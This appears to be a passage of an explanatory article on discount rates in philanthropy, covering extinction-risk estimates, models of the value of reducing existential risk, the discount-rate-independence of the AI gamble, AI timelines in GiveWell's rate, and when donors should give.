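Kudymowa and Hu thought GiveWell's 1.4 percent was in line with other estimates, which ranged from roughly 0.1 to 2.3 percent a year. But the estimates cover different events, and the highest ones are not estimates of extinction risk.

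Open Philanthropy said it would generally use a yearly extinction risk of 0.225 percent for horizons beyond 25 years, based on Ord's one-in-six estimate. Ord's figure is the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100, and it includes permanent collapse as well as extinction. Spread evenly over about 80 years, one in six comes to roughly 0.23 percent a year.

CEARCH, which looks for promising causes for charities, used a discount rate of about 0.003 percent for existential risk and added 0.1 percent for broader uncertainty. A Happier Lives Institute paper suggested 0.18 to 0.4 percent for catastrophes, including national ones. The Stern Review, a 2006 report on climate change for the UK government, used 0.1 percent for the risk of extinction.

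| Estimate | Yearly rate | What it covers | Chance within 100 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stern Review | 0.1% | Extinction | 10% |
| Happier Lives Institute paper | 0.18–0.4% | Global, regional or national catastrophe | 16–33% |
| Open Philanthropy | 0.225% | Extinction | 20% |
| GiveWell | 1.4% | Anything that stops a benefit from arriving | 76% |
| SoGive | 2.3% | Disasters that wipe out a program's benefits | 90% |

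GiveWell's figure need not conflict with Ord's estimate if it describes how often something undoes a local program. If it were a catastrophe rate, it would mean a three-in-four chance of losing humanity's future within a century, far above what Ord estimates. None of these figures comes from a record of past extinctions, and the estimates for extinction alone rest largely on judgement.

### What constant risk does to the value of the future

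A low catastrophe rate does not by itself make reducing risk enormously valuable. Ord showed this with a simple model in *The Precipice*. Tom Adamczewski had described the model at greater length in 2017, and the philosopher David Thorstad extended it in *High risk, low reward*.

Suppose each century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and each carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is

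v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20 percent per century, the future is worth four centuries. At 0.1 percent, it is worth 999.

Now suppose an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Survival secures the value of this century and the chance of later ones, which together are worth v + v(1 − r)/r, or v/r. The gain is therefore

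(f × r) × (v/r) = f × v

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human existence, whether the risk falls from 20 to 10 percent or from 2 to 1 percent. When risk is high, there is more of it to remove, but humanity is also less likely to survive the centuries that follow, and these two effects cancel out. Even removing all of this century's risk gains only one century.

This value is still large, since cutting the risk by 1 percent of its current level would be worth a year of life for everyone on Earth. But it is far below the value of a billion-year future, which many longtermist arguments rely on.

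Thorstad then relaxed the assumptions. If each century is worth more than the last, so that the tenth is worth 10v and the hundredth 100v, the gain becomes f × v/r. A 10 percent cut in risk is then worth half a century's value if the risk is 20 percent, and 500 times a century's value if it is 0.02 percent. If risk is instead cut in every century, reducing a 20 percent risk by a tenth gains only five-ninths of a century's value. In both cases, a higher estimate of the risk makes reducing it less valuable.

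Thorstad concludes that people who think existential risk is high should hesitate to say that reducing it is astronomically valuable. Critics of longtermism may therefore not need pure time preference, since high and lasting risk is already a reason to discount the far future heavily.

### What if the risk later falls?

Many longtermists expect the danger to pass. Ord, following the astronomer Carl Sagan, thinks humanity gained the power to destroy itself before the wisdom to avoid doing so, and that risk will fall if humanity survives this period. The table gives Thorstad's results for a 10 percent cut in this century's risk, measured in centuries of human existence gained. The results assume a risk of 20 percent per century during the dangerous period.

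| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

The gain is large only if the danger is brief and the risk afterwards is very low. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20 percent daily chance of death, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should do a lot to survive the weekend, but the second will almost certainly die within the year and would do better to enjoy the time left.

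Thorstad doubts that risk will fall so far, so soon. Greater wisdom might help, but Sagan and Ord say little about how it would come about. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that richer societies will spend more on safety, but his model treats consumption as the source of the danger, while most people who worry about existential risk blame new technology. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids, but Ord puts the total natural risk at only one in 10,000 this century. Thorstad leaves aside the argument that advanced AI could end the dangerous period.

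The forum essay *The discount rate is not zero* also predicts that danger will continue, because people will keep inventing new threats and making old ones easier to use. It assumes a long-run catastrophe rate of one in 10,000 a year, or about 1 percent per century, and calculates that humanity can expect to last another 8,200 years.

One commenter replied that risk could approach zero within a few centuries. Cheap detection and sterilization could stop pandemics, space settlements could survive local disasters, and well-behaved AI systems could enforce treaties and block dangerous AI systems. The commenter thought such a safe state was more likely than not. Another reader thought misaligned AI could still pose a risk of 1 to 5 percent per century, which would keep the gain at or below the value in the top row of the table.

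The expected gain from reducing risk can be large even if risk is unlikely to fall later. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that risk drops to 0.01 percent per century after two centuries, and that it otherwise stays at 20 percent forever. A 10 percent cut in this century's risk is then worth 1.7 centuries on average, compared with 0.1 if risk were certain to stay high. At a 50 percent chance, it is worth 80 centuries. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* likewise argues that the far future has a negligible effect on the calculation only if the chance of reaching near-zero risk is itself close to zero. Thorstad's objections give reasons to doubt that risk will fall, but they do not establish a probability that low. However, this reply requires letting an unlikely outcome dominate the decision because so much value depends on it.

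## What do these rates imply for AI risk and for when to give?

Advanced AI could make people much better off, or it could kill everyone. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) assumed constant discounting and constant well-being, and found that the choice between accepting this gamble and never building AI does not depend on the discount rate, even though both outcomes stretch far into the future. Ord later showed that the result holds much more widely.

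### When the discount rate cancels out

Without AI, the value of the future is

V = ∫ d(t) n(t) u(t) dt

where d(t) is the discount factor at time t, n(t) is the number of people alive and u(t) is the well-being of each person. Suppose AI multiplies everyone's well-being by k if humanity survives, which has probability s, and otherwise causes immediate extinction, which has a value of zero. The expected value of building AI is s × kV. This equals V when

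s = 1/k

V cancels, and so does the discount factor. The result holds for any discount function that keeps V finite, and for any pattern of population growth and later extinction risk that AI leaves unchanged. An economist who discounts well-being at 1 percent a year and a philosopher who does not discount it at all should therefore agree about this gamble.

If AI would make life ten times better, a 90 percent chance of extinction would be barely worth accepting. Ord finds this a little disconcerting, but notes that it assumes the only alternative is no AI ever. Slower and more careful development might bring the same benefits at a lower risk.

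### How much better could AI make life?

Making life ten times better takes far more than ten times the income. Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times average yearly consumption. Suppose we measure well-being so that the average American now has 6 units a year. If utility curvature, η, is 1, multiplying consumption by 55 raises well-being from 6 units to 10, so k is 1.67 and the break-even extinction risk is 40 percent.

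If η is above 1, well-being has an upper limit no matter how much people consume. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth accepting for immediate, unlimited consumption, according to Jones's formula. The first row uses GiveWell's η.

| η | No growth without AI, any discount rate | 2% growth without AI, 2% discount rate | 2% growth without AI, 0.55% discount rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
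| 1.59 | 22% | 14% | 7% |
| 2 | 14% | 7% | 3% |
| 3 | 8% | 3% | 1% |

The discount rate matters again in the last two columns because ordinary growth would slowly bring people toward the same ceiling. AI then gets them there sooner, so its advantage shrinks over time, while extinction loses everything. The less we discount the future, the less it is worth risking for a head start. (The discount rates in the table apply to well-being and combine pure time preference with birth and death rates.)

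Longer lives change the result because an extra year of life does not lose value the way extra consumption does. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk at η = 2 rises from 7 to 30 percent in the middle column and from 3 to 91 percent in the last one. The 91 percent depends on a constant birth rate, which makes the population grow faster forever once fewer people die. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year, Jones finds that doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of up to 50 percent, which is the s = 1/k rule with k = 2.

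### What is a year of delay worth?

Ord notes that the choice between AI now and AI later does depend on discounting. Suppose well-being is constant apart from the effect of AI, and we discount it at a constant rate r. Counting a year of present well-being as 1, building AI now has an expected value of sk/r. Waiting a year loses about a fraction r of this, or sk, but people get one ordinary year in the meantime, worth 1. If the wait raises the chance of survival by Δ, it adds about Δk/r. Waiting therefore pays if

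Δ > r(s − 1/k)

Suppose s = 0.9 and k = 10. At a discount rate of 1 percent, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of survival by more than about 0.8 percentage points. At 0.1 percent, the threshold is about 0.08 points. Nobody knows the true values of s and k, but for any given values, the required increase is proportional to the discount rate.

GiveWell's 4 percent rate would raise the requirement to 3.2 points, but it is the wrong rate here. It discounts gains in consumption, whereas k already measures well-being. Most of the 4 percent is also unrelated to humanity's survival. For someone with zero pure time preference, r should be the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys humanity's future.

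The answer also depends on whether we count future generations. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) considers only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. It assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could cut death rates to those of healthy 20-year-olds. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years, so if the risk of extinction were below 97 percent, launching immediately would be better than never launching.

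If AI is delayed, some people alive today will die before it arrives. Bostrom's model has a constant death rate, which is 2.5 percent a year if people have 40 years of life remaining. If s = 0.9, a year's delay must then add about 2.2 points to the chance of survival to be worthwhile for them, even with no discounting. The constant rate overstates how many would die. Bostrom also cites 170,000 deaths a day, which is only about 0.8 percent of the world's population a year and lowers the requirement to about 0.6 points, still several times the 0.08 points in the earlier example. Even so, Bostrom finds that a delay of up to several years is often best when the initial risk is substantial and safety research is making progress.

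Bostrom also finds that discounting usually favors a later launch, the opposite of its effect in the example with k = 10. A pure time preference of 3 percent greatly reduces the value of living for centuries but hardly reduces the harm of dying soon. If life after AI would be much better than life now, discounting can instead favor an earlier launch. The term r(s − 1/k) helps explain the switch if k stands for the quality of each year of life. With s = 0.9, it is negative when k is below about 1.1 and positive when k is higher.

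### AI timelines in GiveWell's rate

AI could also affect the benefits of GiveWell's programs. Temporal uncertainty covers major changes in economic structure, and transformative AI is an obvious candidate because it would change the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

The 2022 forum post *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* argued that GiveWell's 1.4 percent was too low for this reason. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra had put the chance of transformative AI by 2040 at 50 percent. If the yearly chance, h, is constant over the 18 years from 2022 to 2040, (1 − h)^18 = 0.5 and h is 3.8 percent, more than twice GiveWell's figure for all causes. A survey of 738 experts gave a median date of 2059, which implies 1.9 percent a year. The post allowed for some overlap with the existing 1.4 percent and suggested a total discount rate of about 7 percent, which would cut the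 cost-effectiveness of deworming by 45 to 46 percent.

Forecast timelines have since become much shorter. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, interviewed Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Erdil, the more cautious of the two, has a median date of 2040 for full automation. Cotra's median was also 2040, but that year is now only about 14 years away, so the implied yearly chance is about 5 percent. With the same allowance for overlap, GiveWell's total rate would be a little over 8 percent, and deworming's income gains would lose about 55 percent of their estimated value.

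Kokotajlo thinks there is a more than 50 percent chance that AI more competent than any human expert will arrive before 2029, which implies a chance of at least 28 percent a year. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, all predicted that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 without a deliberate slowdown. Patel used to expect superintelligence to take most of a decade or longer, but now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, according to *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*.

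| Forecast | Event | Implied yearly chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 expert survey: 50% by 2059 | Transformative AI | 1.9% |
| Cotra, 2022: 50% by 2040 | Transformative AI | 3.8% |
| Erdil, 2026: 50% by 2040 | Full automation | 5% |
| Kokotajlo, 2026: over 50% before 2029 | AI better than any human expert | Over 28% |

Adding 28 percentage points to GiveWell's rate would discount future benefits too heavily, because it assumes the same high risk every year for decades. It would leave deworming's income gains worth only about 3 percent of the current estimate. If there is instead a 50 percent chance that AI soon wipes out all the gains and a 50 percent chance that it never affects them, the gains keep half their value. *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* itself recommends replacing the constant rate with an estimate, for each year, of the chance that no major change has happened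 by then.

AI's arrival would not necessarily wipe out the benefits either. A commenter on the 2022 post said the poorest countries might not feel much effect for years, and the author agreed that a slow transition would weaken the argument.

If AI makes recipients richer, the effect belongs in consumption growth, g, not in temporal uncertainty. If consumption rose tenfold, a given percentage gain in consumption would keep 26 percent of its value at η = 1.59 and all of its value at η = 1. Assuming that AI's arrival would wipe out the whole benefit of deworming therefore overstates the loss, unless AI also eliminates the jobs that dewormed children would have had.

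Lives saved may become more valuable, since a child saved today might live to benefit from better medicine. For this reason, the same commenter suggested discounting them only for the risk of extinction or global catastrophe. A 1 percent chance of the 1,400-year life in Bostrom's model would add 14 years to that child's life expectancy.

The distinction between lives and income also limits how much a higher rate would change GiveWell's recommendations. GiveWell staff did not expect even a 10 percent rate to change the list of top charities. Income makes up only 20 to 30 percent of those charities' benefits. At 10 percent, deworming's income benefits lose two-thirds of their value, and the same loss across the top charities' income benefits would reduce their total benefits by 13 to 20 percent.

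### The case for giving later

Donors can also invest their money and give it away later. The economist Philip Trammell argues that a patient donor can often do more good this way, because market interest rates partly reflect other people's impatience.

*RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later* (Trammell 2018) gives the example of a market that returns 7 percent a year, where investors discount their own future well-being by 2 percent a year. The cost of adding a unit of well-being then rises by about 5 percent a year. A donor with zero pure time preference can therefore do about 2 percent more good by investing for a year before giving, and about 2.6 times as much good by investing for 50 years.

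A 2 percent yearly risk of losing the money would cancel this gain. A government could seize the fund, or later trustees could abandon its aims. The argument also assumes that investors are impatient. Some economists think investors demand a return mainly because future payoffs are uncertain. Trammell acknowledges this possibility but thinks the evidence favors some pure impatience. The argument covers only spending that raises well-being at about the time of the gift, so it does not show that donors should delay funding research or work to reduce extinction risk.

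Land prices show how cheaply patient people can buy influence over the future. In the interview *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’*, Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020) discuss a 100-year lease that costs about 90 percent as much as owning the land outright. Someone who buys the land and sells the lease therefore pays, on net, only about 10 percent of the land's price to control it after the 100 years end.

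When to give also depends on other donors' plans. In *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, Trammell (2021) models donors who fund the same public good but differ in patience. In the simplest cases, only the impatient donors give at first. Extra money does less good while they are spending heavily, so the patient donors save until the impatient donors have spent their money, then fund everything themselves. In *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, Trammell (2020) concludes that under standard assumptions patient donors should invest most of their resources in most circumstances.

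Like longtermists, GiveWell has zero pure time preference, so this argument applies to both. But the benefits of early gifts can also compound for recipients, which is why GiveWell includes 0.9 percent for this in its rate.

The forum post *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* compares investment returns with income growth. Global shares have returned about 5.2 percent a year after inflation over 125 years, while the income threshold for the world's poorest tenth has grown by 2.62 percent a year over 35 years. If η = 1, the good done by giving a poor person an extra dollar falls by about 2.62 percent a year, so investing first does more good. If η = 1.59, it falls by about 4.2 percent a year, and a 1 percent yearly risk of losing the fund, which the post suggests as an example, would cancel the advantage of waiting.

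GiveWell's full set of assumptions favors giving now, because it implies a discount rate of 7.1 percent on dollars, well above the 5.2 percent return. But 1.4 percentage points of that rate are for temporal uncertainty, and a fund that has not yet spent its money can avoid some of that risk by responding to events. Without those 1.4 points, the rate would be 5.7 percent, only slightly above the return.

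In *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, Bouchard (2025) objects that poor people could invest the money themselves. If a donor gave them $10 billion today and they earned 7 percent a year, they would have $8.68 trillion in a century, as much as a foundation would have by investing it for them. If they would rather spend some of it now, Bouchard thinks that is probably better for them. Trammell replied that people give too little weight to their own future and to their descendants, so a donor who cares about all of them equally should be more patient than the recipients would be. They disagree partly about whether donors should override recipients' choices, and that question can't be settled by choosing a discount rate.

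Bouchard adds that saving lives may become more expensive. At $5,500 per life, $10 billion would save about 1.8 million people now. If poor countries become as rich as the United States is today and the cost per life rises to $7.5 million, the $8.68 trillion would save only about 1.2 million. Trammell answers that the argument for patience requires only that some later date is probably better than today, not that the best date is 100 years away.

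### Why Coefficient Giving decided to give sooner

In July 2026 Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) calls this a one-off surge that will nearly double the total Coefficient Giving had committed over the previous decade.

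The main reason was that Coefficient Giving expects much more money for global health in the coming years, both from its main funder, Good Ventures, and from others. As more donors compete to fund the best programs, saving a life will cost more, so Coefficient Giving wants to spend more while opportunities are cheaper. Charities also need time to hire staff and expand before they can use larger sums well. In *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), GiveWell likewise predicts substantial new funding and says it needs to prepare.

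In this reasoning, as in Trammell's model, the best time to give depends on when others will give. Trammell's patient donor waits because others are spending now. Coefficient Giving expects others to give later, so it is spending now. It acknowledges that the future money depends on extremely volatile assets and may never arrive.

A secondary reason was that Coefficient Giving thinks transformative AI, if the world handles it safely, could make people much richer and reduce the need for aid. A fixed budget for global health would then do more good if spent sooner. A third reason was that Good Ventures has long preferred to spend faster.

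AI could also make aid more necessary. In June 2026 Coefficient Giving invited proposals for research and practical work on global health in a world with transformative AI. Mousa, the program officer who announced the call, described one scenario in which explosive growth makes it technically possible to end poverty quickly, but the poor might not share in the gains. In another, automation eliminates the factory work and service exports that have helped poor countries develop, and their governments lose the tax revenue that pays for health care. Money saved for later could be especially valuable in the second scenario.
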